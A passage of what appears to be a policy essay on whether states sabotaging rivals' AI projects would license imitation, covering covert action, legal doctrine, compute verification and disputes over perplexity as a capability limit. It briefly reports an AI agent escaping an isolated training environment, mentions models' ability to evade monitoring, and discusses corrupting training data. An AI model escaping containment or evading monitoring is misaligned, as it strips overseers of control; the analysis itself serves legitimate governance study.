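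China could use the opening sentence more plausibly, since the leading projects are already American. It could also cite American speeches in support. In a column of 9 September, Hu, the former *Global Times* editor, reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the day before that if China got ahead in AI nothing else would matter. Hu mentions a view that Bessent was partly trying to win over Americans who object to data centres near their homes. A Chinese official could still repeat the remark with the countries exchanged, and in that version the rival would already be ahead. As a reason for distrust, the official could cite a speech in which, by Hu's account, the deputy director of the CIA called private Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology legitimate targets for espionage. There is little public sign, however, that China's leaders believe the opening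 sentence.

Russia could say the same about American projects and perhaps about Chinese ones. Its own AI programme is weak, but its large nuclear arsenal gives it a particular reason to take seriously the suggestion that superintelligence might undo nuclear deterrence. A government with little hope of catching up could also easily say "our last chance to act". Russia would have more trouble with the sentence about limits, because an American government could ask what limits Russia had ever offered in return.

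Much of the statement could be true for a smaller power for a long time. It has no prospect of matching the leaders, and it cannot make them accept inspections. It probably could not do much damage to a data centre in Texas, but "our rival" might be a neighbour that had bought a large computing cluster from abroad, and the "power that we could not resist" might be a regional advantage in drones or cyberattack. A small intelligence service is less likely to have good evidence of any of this, and the sentence about protecting sources would hide the lack of evidence as well as it hides a superpower's secrets.

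So every one of the four speakers except the United States could apply the opening sentence to an American project today. Changing the danger from domination to loss of control would not solve this problem. A claim that a rival was about to build a system nobody could control would apply most naturally to the most advanced projects, which are mostly American, and even an ally could make it. An American government that wanted to establish this rule would be offering it first to people with reasons to use it against American companies.

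The test is limited because it covers only the wording of the statement. A government that hears the statement also considers who is making it, and may believe one speaker but not another.

### How the example could spread

A precedent could influence other states through legal argument, political cover or imitation, and secret evidence affects the three in different ways.

Legal argument is the narrowest route, in which a later state cites the earlier act as authority for its own. This works only if the first state acted openly, gave a legal reason and met with some acceptance, so unexplained sabotage sets almost no precedent. Other governments can also block this argument by saying that the act was unlawful, which is why Chatham House regrets the vague statements at the Security Council. Published proof from the first state would limit the precedent, because governments could accept its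 action and still refuse the next state that offered none.

A state can get political cover from an earlier attack without citing it or offering a legal theory. Its own use of force does it less political damage because its critics have done something similar or kept quiet when others did. Chatham House expects Western objections to "further Russian aggression or potential Chinese expansionism" to meet charges of hypocrisy. Russia could use an American attack on a laboratory to deflect criticism even of something that had nothing to do with AI. Published proof would weaken the charge of hypocrisy but probably not remove it, since the accuser could ignore the proof.

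A government that sees sabotage succeed and go unpunished may imitate it without ever explaining itself. Chatham House describes a similar restraint on assassination, where leaders hesitate to kill their foreign counterparts in case someone then tries to kill them. Such a restraint depends on expectations, and one conspicuous breach can change them. Proof makes little difference here, because other governments learn the same things about the method and its consequences for the attacker whether the intelligence behind a successful operation was right or wrong. A rival may also know who was responsible when the public does not.

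Reactions to the CNAS exercise on intervention partly illustrate the last two mechanisms, although nobody has attacked anything. Hu (2026) set out how China should respond to a strike on its data centres in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, whose title calls for hitting back at targets on American soil. He remarked that officials in both countries avoid speculating in public about such a confrontation. Hu wrote as a private citizen and retired journalist with an online following, and his column is commentary, not Chinese policy.

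Hu proposed that China treat a strike as a declaration of war and first hit American bases in the Asia-Pacific and American data centres in the region. He said it should also hit the United States itself, and suggested using an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead. He wants China to have more than 1,000 ready nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He says he does not want a war, and that firmness and preparation are the best way to avoid one.

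Most of this is not a licence effect, because Hu is describing retaliation after an attack. A missile strike on Chinese territory would give China a strong claim to self-defence under the existing rules, though its response would still have to be necessary and proportionate. He does not argue that China may strike American projects first. But he also asks for a Chinese think tank to publish policy proposals that answer the CNAS report in kind. If one did, an American suggestion would have led to a Chinese one before anyone had sabotaged anything, and the Chinese one might be harsher, because Hu believed that CNAS had openly advocated strikes. In his column of 9 September, Hu concedes that a think tank's report is not American policy, but he still warns readers not to imagine that the United States will keep to the rules. A government that agreed with him would have less reason to keep to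 them itself.

Hu's first column also quotes William Hartung, the American arms analyst, who warned that an attack on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. This objection concerns immediate consequences and would hold even if no other state copied the attack. If a strike did lead to such a war, few governments would want to repeat it. A quiet cyberattack that set a rival back a year and provoked no large response would be a more attractive example. Advocates of sabotage prefer the mild options because they are less likely to start a war, and other states would find them easier to copy for the same reason.

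### Can states tell the cases apart?

Defenders of a particular strike can reply that governments do not treat all force alike. Chatham House notes that some Western states supported the American strikes on Iran in June 2025. The Council's debate in 2026 dealt mostly with Iran's record and its attacks on neighbouring countries. Governments that tolerated these strikes could tell themselves that they had accepted force only against Iran.

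This is a serious reply, because lawyers and diplomats distinguish cases all the time. But a distinction limits a precedent only if outsiders can check it and the next state cannot simply claim it too. Treaty breach best meets both conditions. Iran had accepted obligations and inspectors, so a body other than its enemies could report on whether it was complying, and the exception would not justify attacking a state that had made no such promise. In their petition, the scholars identify a weakness even here, since Israel, which attacked first, had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The distinction is not yet available for AI, because no treaty limits how powerful a system a state may build.

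Distinguishing states by regime is much less secure. An American official might say that only a dictatorship's project justifies sabotage. Hu writes that imperialism by its nature uses any means, including military adventures, to preserve its hegemony, and cites American conduct towards Venezuela and Panama as evidence. A Chinese official who sorted countries by regime would class the United States as dangerous, and no third party could settle the disagreement.

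Threats lie in between. If a government publicly announced that it would use AI to subjugate its neighbours, everyone could read the announcement, and a rule that required one would not allow action against companies that build models to sell. But governments rarely announce such plans. A rule that counted looser statements would cover a good deal of ordinary political talk about winning the AI race, much of it American.

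The other common reply is that a state set on using force needs no licence. The UN panel's own account supports this reply. The panel wrote that states broke the Charter's rules "literally hundreds of times" between 1945 and the end of the Cold War, and that Article 51 only rarely gave them a credible justification. It also conceded that some states would always feel free to do whatever they thought their citizens' safety required.

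But a precedent would not change what these determined states do. It would matter more to a government whose ministers disagreed, or one that needed an ally's airfields or feared sanctions, and to the countries deciding whether to impose sanctions. In 2004 the panel believed that expectations of legal compliance were much higher than in the Cold War, but Chatham House now describes a world in which governments no longer treat the law as decisive. If Chatham House is right, a state that wanted an excuse for disabling an AI project would already have several, and a new one would matter mainly if it fitted the case better. An American strike on a Chinese data centre would be a much closer precedent for a Chinese strike on an American one than anything that has happened in Iran.

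## Two reasons to doubt that precedent matters: secrecy and power

The argument about licences assumes that other governments would learn of a preventive attack and be influenced by it. But many proposals for stopping a rival's AI project involve small, quiet operations, and some lawyers and scholars of covert action think these can leave the rules on force unharmed. Other writers doubt that the rules influence anyone much, in which case one more breach would change little.

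### Sabotage that needs no excuse

In *Attacking Big Data* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered whether the United States could lawfully slow China's AI development by corrupting or blocking the data that Chinese systems learn from. Both teach law in the United States, and the institute is part of the military academy at West Point.

They begin by arguing that China's AI research is extremely unlikely to amount to an armed attack, even an imminent one, so it gives the United States no right of self-defence. In most cases it does not breach the rule against intervention either, so the United States could not respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps, short of force, that a state may take in response to another state's wrong.

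But a state needs an excuse only if it breaks a rule. Corn and Jensen argue that corrupting data would probably fall below the use-of-force threshold, the level of harm above which an operation counts as force under Article 2(4). They say the same of the great majority of cyber operations, including some that disrupt their targets. Many lawyers call Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, a use of force, but Corn and Jensen point out that no state has done so.

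The rule against intervention is a greater obstacle. It prohibits coercion, and Corn and Jensen think that whether an operation is coercive depends on its intended result. If the United States corrupted the data to dictate China's choices, or to stop China from doing something it had a protected right to do, that might be coercion. A carefully limited operation might not be. Corn and Jensen add that no rule makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, just as none does for espionage. They say they are not advocating such operations, and they acknowledge that there is little, if any, state practice on coercive cyber intervention.

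On this reading, a government could sabotage an AI project without saying that an attack was imminent or stretching the meaning of self-defence. It would not legally need to make any claim about the project's capabilities, so other governments would not have to accept one they could not check. The ban on force would remain intact because the government would not have claimed an exception to it.

The argument covers less than the advocates of sabotage want, though. Spoiled data might slow a project down, but a state that believed its rival was months from decisive power would want to stop it, and an operation that wrecked a large computing centre would be much harder to place below the threshold. Treating quiet sabotage as lawful also avoids setting a precedent only by permitting it for every state from the start. If interfering with training data breaks no rule, China may do it to American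 companies without needing an American precedent or a fear of American dominance to justify it.

### The objection from sovereignty

Many governments reject the idea that quiet interference can be lawful. The African Union (2024), in a common position on international law in cyberspace, holds that any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems on another's territory is unlawful, however little harm it causes. Under that position, Corn and Jensen's careful operation would be unlawful if it involved entering a Chinese system, whatever it did next.

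The African Union's reason is close to the worry about licences. States differ enormously in technical skill, so a rule that allowed intrusions below some level of harm would in practice be reserved for the most powerful states, a phrase the position borrows from the Corfu Channel judgment. The African Union also defines coercion broadly, as a policy designed to restrain another state's will, including threats and failed attempts. Under that definition, a campaign of sabotage meant to make a rival abandon its project would be coercive even if the rival carried on.

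In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Masahiro Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, describes this as one of three views and groups France with the African Union. Most Western states, including Japan, accept that sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace but find a breach only where an operation causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with the work of government. Britain does not accept that international law yet contains such a rule. The United States has said only that an operation may be unlawful "in certain circumstances".

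Corrupting training data is hard to classify under the middle view, because it causes no physical damage and nobody may be able to demonstrate a loss of function until the finished system misbehaves, perhaps years later. Kurosaki thinks AI is pushing customary law towards the African Union's position, both because of this difficulty and because more states now have AI projects to protect. He cites a count of nearly 130 national initiatives in more than 50 countries by January 2026.

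He may be right about the direction, but the practice of the strongest cyber powers still points the other way. Ashley Deeks (2016) observed in *Intelligence Agencies and International Law* that states have historically treated intelligence operations as exempt from the limits on what they may do in each other's territory. States that spy on one another every day have not treated every intrusion as a breach. The law on quiet sabotage is unsettled, and a government could find respectable lawyers on either side.

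The US government has a practical reason to hesitate to adopt Corn and Jensen's view. Kurosaki's paradox is that the legal position that leaves American agencies free to enter foreign networks also leaves American AI companies without clear protection when foreigners enter theirs. In recent years the government has treated model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, as a national security asset. An American president who sabotaged Chinese training data and called it lawful would find it hard to protest when China did the same.

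Even if the African Union is right, quiet sabotage damages a rule other than the ban on force, and a breach of that rule entitles the victim to countermeasures but not to self-defence. A defender of quiet sabotage can therefore admit that it is unlawful and still maintain that it does not weaken the ban on force.

### Can a secret protect a rule?

That defence has a longer history in the study of covert action. In law it rests on the Nicaragua judgment, which held that a state can break a rule without weakening it. Kurosaki applies this to cyber operations. China denied stealing personnel records from the US government, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion. Neither claimed a right to carry out such operations, so the rule they were accused of breaking kept its authority.

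Michael Poznansky, a political scientist, found similar behaviour in American attempts to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War. Erica De Bruin's review of his book for the Modern War Institute at West Point cites a count of 64 covert operations and six overt ones between 1947 and 1989, though fewer than 40 per cent of the covert ones installed a new regime. The book, *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020), attributes the preference for covert action to the law. American leaders acted openly when they could find an exemption from the rule against intervention, as in the Dominican Republic and Grenada, and covertly when they could not, as in Cuba and Chile. President Eisenhower complained that if not for the Organization of American States and "its abhorrence of intervention", he would have to think about building up forces at Guantanamo.

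If Poznansky is right, secrecy let leaders break a rule while still showing it some deference. De Bruin is convinced by the evidence that officials worried about reputation but doubts the comparison between covert and overt cases. The overt operations involved 21,000 and 8,000 troops, so American leaders may have acted openly because the stakes were higher. The book also shows that the law gave limited protection, since it changed the method but did not stop the attempts. De Bruin reports Poznansky's point that secrecy may even have made leaders readier to take risks, because it shielded them from some of the blame for failure.

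Austin Carson, another political scientist, gives a different reason for secrecy in *Secret Wars* (2018; discussed in Goddard (2020), *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*). He argues that governments hide their interventions in wars to keep the wars small. In Korea, the Soviet Union secretly deployed an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people in air combat and air defence. American intelligence soon detected them, but the US government also kept the secret because public knowledge would have brought pressure to retaliate. Carson's theory accounts for 12 of the 16 interventions he studied. By analogy, a government that discovered sabotage in one of its AI laboratories might say nothing, and there would be no public attack for anyone to condemn, excuse or cite as a precedent.

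The analogy weakens as the stakes rise. John Schuessler, one of the reviewers, suggests that the great powers fought these wars in secret because they could tolerate losing them, and he doubts that the pattern would hold in a conflict over Taiwan. The case for sabotaging an AI project depends on the assumption that the loser of the race might be permanently at its rival's mercy. A state that believed losing its own project carried this risk would have less reason to accept an attack quietly.

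The most direct evidence that publicity can harm a rule comes from research on nuclear weapons. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson modelled a well-informed state that wants to uphold a rule, sees a second state break it, and must decide whether to tell a third. Telling the third state can help to organise punishment and reassure others, but it can also do harm in two ways. The third state may learn that breaches are more common than it thought, and conclude that its own would bring less disgrace (pessimism). Or it may learn that a neighbour is becoming dangerous, and break the rule to protect itself (threat). Carnegie and Carson then read declassified American documents on other countries' nuclear programmes. They found that officials hid what they knew when they thought a programme could no longer be stopped and was likely to provoke others, and otherwise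 tended to share it.

Both mechanisms could apply to AI. If the world learned that someone had disabled a leading data centre, other governments might decide that such attacks were normal, or that their own centres would be next. But Carnegie and Carson studied a state hiding other people's breaches to protect a rule, and a saboteur hiding its own breach has simpler motives. Their documents are also better evidence of what American officials feared than of what publicity would have caused. Carnegie and Carson also warn that concealment can erode a rule over time, because states that know someone is hiding breaches may suspect breaches that never happened. Laboratories often have accidents, and a government that believed secret sabotage was common could blame any accident on a rival.

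### Who keeps the secret, and from whom

Carson argues that other major powers almost always detect a covert intervention. The states most able to copy an attack on an AI project are therefore among the most likely to find out about it, while the public and smaller governments remain unaware. This kind of secrecy can block legal argument about the attack, but it does little to stop other states from copying it.

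The secret may also get out more widely. News reports exposed the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba before it began in 1961, and the Kennedy administration went ahead anyway. Its chief planner was content that the operation remained "technically deniable". Everyone could then see that the United States had used force without defending it in law. Carson sees some value in such open secrets, because a government that refuses to confirm the obvious signals that it wants to keep a conflict limited. But they are less reassuring to a third country trying to work out which rules still apply.

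Alexandra Perina, a US State Department lawyer whose article Kenneth Anderson (2015) presented in *Black Holes and Open Secrets*, writes that a covert breach may do less damage than an open one because it sets no precedent. But unacknowledged conduct also casts doubt on whether a rule binds anyone, and over time it may help the rule fall out of use. Perina adds that a state acting covertly takes no part in the public debate, which distorts the evidence other governments use to form their legal judgements.

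The loss of evidence is especially serious when the target is an AI project. A government that openly disables a rival's computing centre makes a claim that allies and former officials can contradict, but a covert saboteur could misjudge one project after another without anyone outside a small circle knowing there was a judgement to question. Covert sabotage may therefore preserve the wording of the ban on force while weakening the expectation that a state which harms another must give a reason.

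Secrecy is also hard to combine with deterrence. A single operation might stay hidden, but Mutual Assured AI Malfunction requires rivals to expect sabotage. A state cannot make its general practice of sabotage known and also rely on secrecy to keep each act from influencing other states.

### The claim that power decides anyway

The best-known argument that the ban on force does little to restrain states is *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970), by the American lawyer Thomas Franck. Writing twenty-five years after the UN Charter, he listed many breaches by large and small countries and concluded that national interest, above all that of the superpowers, had usually prevailed over treaty obligations. In *What Happens Now?* (2003), written after the invasion of Iraq, he repeated that conclusion.

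In one pair of Franck's cases, an American intervention may have made a later Soviet one easier to defend without making it more likely. In 1965 President Johnson explained the American landing in the Dominican Republic by the need to prevent "another Communist state in this hemisphere". Three years later Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, wrote that the country was responsible to all the socialist countries as well as to its own people. Both governments were claiming the right to police a region, which could suggest a licence effect. But the Soviet Union had already crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, so it hardly needed Johnson's example.

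Louis Henkin, another American lawyer, replied to Franck in 1971 that it was too early to declare the rule dead. He agreed that it was in grave condition. But its purpose was to set a standard of conduct and discourage breaches, and he held that it had done both. Counting the wars that governments started, as Franck could, will always make a rule look weaker than it is, because nobody can list the wars that ministers considered and dropped. For the same reason, Henkin's claim can't be disproved, since he could say of any peaceful year that the law had helped.

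Later sceptics went further. The law professor Michael Glennon argued, according to a 2003 summary in *The Wilson Quarterly*, that states had broken the Charter's rules so often that the rules no longer operated. He had already applied this view to Iraq in the *New York Times*, writing that an attack would not be unlawful even without the Security Council's approval. Marcelo Kohen, in *Is the U.S. Practice of Using Force Changing International Law?*, called this a radical assertion without a solid legal foundation.

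Glennon's argument is awkward for anyone who thinks that precedent is unimportant. He maintained that breaches had worn out the rule, and he cited them as a reason why the next attack would be lawful. On that view, each breach helped to free later governments, which is a clear description of the licence effect. Someone who thinks that power matters and precedent does not therefore has to say that the rule was always weak, and that governments did what they would have done without it.

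The war that began on 28 February 2026 has prompted a version of this doubt that allows for governments still quoting the UN Charter. Davit Khachatryan's *The Best Available Self-Defense* (August 2026), an essay on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the Charter's idea of self-defence "survives only as vocabulary". In his account, both sides invoked Article 51. Iran, the first to be attacked, had the better claim at the outset, but it then hit countries that had not attacked it. The United States blockaded Iranian ports after negotiations failed and used the blockade as leverage. In July it responded to a breach of the ceasefire by bombing, though the law does not allow force as a reprisal.

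Khachatryan blames the Security Council's paralysis. Under the Charter, self-defence is supposed to last only until the Council takes over. In March the Council demanded that Iran stop attacking its neighbours but said nothing about the original strikes, an omission he attributes to the American veto. With no prospect of help from the Council, each side did what it thought its interests required. He does not call this lawful. He thinks a rule can survive being broken, but not if self-defence comes to mean whatever a government feels entitled to do.

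One war between bitter enemies is limited evidence for judging a rule that binds nearly every state. Thirteen Council members voted for the March resolution and none voted against it, which suggests that governments still find the rule useful against some states. But if any grievance can pass as self-defence, a government that disables a rival's laboratory will send the Council much the same letter justifying itself, whether or not another state has sent one before.

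### Venezuela and Taiwan

Commentators disagreed about whether precedent matters after American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in January 2026. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), some analysts thought the raid would make it easier for Beijing to assert its interests forcefully, including over Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Strikes on Venezuela Will Not Embolden China to Invade Taiwan* argued that China had held back because it was not confident of winning without unacceptable losses, not because it lacked an American precedent, and that the raid had not changed that.

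The same reasoning would apply to data centres. Russia or China would sabotage an American AI project if it had the means and did not fear retaliation, whether or not the United States had sabotaged a rival's project first. An American president who held back to preserve the norm would therefore gain no protection.

The Council's own analysis shows why Taiwan is an unusually favourable example for this view. Beijing regards the island as part of China, so it believes the rules between states do not apply there. It could not use that argument to justify an attack on a laboratory in California. The analysis also concedes that the Venezuelan raid might make it harder for the United States to argue for intervening on Taiwan's behalf, though it predicts that Washington would intervene anyway if vital US interests required it.

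The "acceptable cost" of an attack includes sanctions and lost allies as well as military losses. Archival records cited by Poznansky show officials weighing such losses. In the months before the Bay of Pigs, the diplomat Thomas Mann warned that open intervention in Cuba could have a "catastrophic" effect on American leadership in the region. People who think only in terms of power can accept this, but they must then accept that an earlier attack might make a later one less damaging to the attacker.

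### How the historical record could tell them apart

The views on offer lead to different expectations about what other states do after a preventive attack.

| View | What should follow an attack | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| The attack licenses others | States with rivals of their own act more readily, and some cite the attack by name. Outsiders condemn the next one less. | Condemnation stays firm, and states with both motive and means still hold back. |
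| The rules adapt | Governments settle on a narrow exception and accept it even when an adversary relies on it. | Each government accepts the exception only for itself and its friends. |
| Secrecy protects the rule | Covert attacks lead to fewer imitations and excuses than open ones. States without a legal argument keep hiding what they do. | Rivals who detect a covert attack copy it, or states stop troubling to hide. |
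| Power decides | Attacks follow changes in capability, opportunity and fear of retaliation. | A state acts only after a precedent, although its means and risks have not changed. |

De Bruin also predicts from Poznansky's work that if the rules lose their force, open attempts at regime change should carry fewer penalties and so become more common. The equivalent for weapons programmes would be a shift from deniable sabotage to announced strikes.

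Citing a precedent is weak evidence that it mattered, because a government that has already decided to attack will cite whatever precedent is available. The licence view needs cases in which the example affected the decision or softened the response. Timing is better evidence, particularly if a state had wanted to act for years and did so only after the precedent. The best evidence would be records of what ministers said to each other, but governments usually release those decades later, if at all.

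Historians can study only the covert operations that came to light. Dan Reiter, another contributor to Goddard's roundtable, warns that the record is probably thinnest for recent and small interventions and for those by authoritarian governments. The known cases therefore make covert operations seem more likely to be exposed than they are, and they are unlikely to include any quiet sabotage that left the rule unchanged.

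## Can a claim about a rival's AI be shown to outsiders?

A government that disables a rival's AI project and wants other states to accept its reasons has to convince them that the rival has the necessary hardware and is using it for a particular kind of project, such as one that aims to automate AI research. It also has to convince them that the project will soon produce a dangerous capability, and that the rival will then misuse that capability or lose control of it.

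The claim is false if any of these is false, so a government can be fairly confident about each and still probably be wrong. In an invented example, a government is 95 per cent sure about the hardware, 80 per cent sure about the kind of project if the hardware is there, and 50 per cent sure about each of the other two if everything before them is true. The chance that the whole claim is true is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 19 per cent.

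Evidence of a rival's intentions is harder to share than evidence of its facilities. Almost anyone can buy satellite pictures of a data centre, but the evidence for what the rival's leaders intend may be a single overheard conversation.

### Chips and buildings

Outsiders can check the hardware better than anything else in the claim. Training a leading AI system takes many thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimated how small a site can be before the usual methods stop finding it, measuring size in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. A site of 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but satellites can see its cooling towers, which few buildings of that size have. One program for spotting data centres in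 satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100 the whole site fits in a 12-metre container.

Electricity records are less useful. A steady load of 10 megawatts shows up clearly, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines produce similar loads, and a foreign government would need the power company's help to see the records.

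AI chips can also be traced through sales. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest to their owners, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. The limit is loose, at about a hundred times the size of the smallest site that satellites reliably find.

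All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to hide. They also warn that their detection limit comes from a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide a data center on the sea floor. They found that a state could supply and cool 100,000 H100s under water but would struggle to repair them. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and technicians can't easily reach a sealed capsule on the seabed. Teague and colleagues think a disguised or underground site on land is more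 likely. An underwater site would be easiest to notice during construction, they found, because few shipyards and cable-laying ships could do the work. Once it was running, its heat would probably not show at the surface except in calm, shallow water, so a state that missed the construction might never find the site.

A claim that a rival has a very large data centre would usually be easy to support, and third countries could check it. But such a centre is not very suspicious, since companies build them openly to sell services. A hidden site would be far more suspicious and far harder to prove. If the claim were false, the accused state would also struggle to disprove it, because it would have no site to show.

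### What the chips are doing

A data centre training a dangerous system may look exactly like one answering customers' questions. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment. Satellite images could hardly have confirmed the pause, because the same chips could have served customers in the meantime. The people who can say what a centre is doing are the lab's staff, perhaps its cloud provider and its own government, and any spies who have got inside.

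Jason Ross Arnold's criticism of MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, centres on the difficulty of observing a rival's progress. His guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes four problems: chips, computing power and data centres are poor proxies for progress; progress may come in spurts that observers cannot follow in time; the work may be spread over many labs and sites; and the spying needed to follow it may itself provoke the other side. In his example, American officials see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service.

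Arnold cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence against using chips as a proxy. In January 2025 it released R1, a model developed with considerably less money and much less infrastructure than leading American models required. The company gave much of the credit to better algorithms. The release alarmed investors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, which inferred that American intelligence agencies had not done enough to warn these officials.

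The DeepSeek R1 episode is good evidence that people who count chips can misjudge a rival. It is weaker evidence about intelligence services, since officials might have ignored a warning or preferred not to mention it later. The uncertainty also ended quickly, because DeepSeek published the model and anyone could test it. A project that a rival wanted to sabotage would probably stay secret for longer. A government embarrassed by one such surprise might overcorrect and suspect every modest Chinese computing site of developing a model like R1.

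Algorithms are hard to observe because researchers can develop many of them on very little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and a DeepSeek model needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a lab that wants to advance the frontier eventually has to run bigger tests, which are easier to notice. Even then, an observer would see that many chips were in use, but not which idea was being tested.

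Watching people is an alternative. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers could advance the frontier, and an intelligence service could track who changes jobs or stops publishing, and try to recruit some of them. This would be much less useful if AI systems did the research, because they are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, and there would be fewer people who could leak.

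This is a serious problem for MAIM, because its leading advocates draw their clearest red line at an intelligence recursion. They can reply that a recursion would need a huge fleet of AIs and therefore a great many chips. But an observer would still have to tell chips running artificial researchers from chips running a commercial service.

Arnold thinks that Chinese spies currently have an easier job than American ones, because security at Western labs is lax and China places few limits on its own counter-intelligence. American agencies can, however, learn something from the many models that Chinese firms publish. If he is right, China could have better evidence about an American project than the United States has about a Chinese one, and so a better case for preventive action under the rule that American strategists propose.

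MAIM's proposers recognise that states could misidentify AI projects. By Arnold's account, they want states to develop ways to "distinguish between destabilizing AI projects and acceptable use", so that no state disables a data centre that only runs consumer services. They also expect AI-assisted verification to help once development needs less computing power. Arnold replies that these tools do not exist and may not exist until a rival has passed the critical thresholds.

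Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that rival AI projects are probably visible enough for now, because frontier training needs so many advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. They also point out that under a regime of sabotage threats, labs would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments see in. Better transparency could ease this difficulty, but most of the 28 checks that Scher lists, such as resident auditors and automated review of a lab's code, depend on the host government's cooperation. A government planning to strike has probably already decided that it will not get that cooperation.

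### The builders have no agreed yardstick

Even if an intelligence service got past all these obstacles and obtained a rival lab's internal measurements, it would still have to say how close the lab was to a dangerous capability. In late 2026 the leading American labs were arguing in public about how to measure that.

On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a common measure. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he argues that most progress in AI comes from training better predictors of text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the probabilities that it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next, then

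log-perplexity = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*

A lower log-perplexity is better. A value of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one half. Researchers also call this measure the pretraining loss, after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

Pachocki suggested that labs commit to not crossing common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but wrote, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He can see more of OpenAI's work than any foreign spy is likely to. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed the idea eight days later and called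 perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". As Constantin noted, they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that labs kept to it.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, covers the 13 OpenAI models for which Pachocki gave results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. But OpenAI tested the models on text from its own private codebase, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. A foreign government that cited the acceleration as grounds for sabotage would be relying on OpenAI's own figures.

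Comparisons between labs are even harder. Davidmanheim, writing on the web forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. If one treats the word as a single token, its log-perplexity is 1.39. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69. The second model looks much closer to any fixed limit on log-perplexity, even though both predicted the word equally well.

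On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's article and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his reasons.

Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined scale of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. A lab could also avoid the limit at almost no cost by training a model in ways that worsened its loss without making it less capable. A limit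 on pretraining would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models departing from human intentions.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also wants to know what share of the work of developing new models is done by AI. This may be the most relevant measure for a government worried about recursive self-improvement, but it depends on a lab's internal working habits, which outsiders are least able to see.

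Nobody in this exchange doubts that AI is improving fast. A government can worry about that without an exact figure, but it needs something close to one to claim that a rival is months from decisive power. Two honest experts with the same stolen file could rank a lab's models in opposite orders if one looked at loss and the other at performance. A government that wanted to act could choose the measure that made its rival look closest to decisive power, and the rival could answer with one that made its project look harmless.

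### Misuse and loss of control

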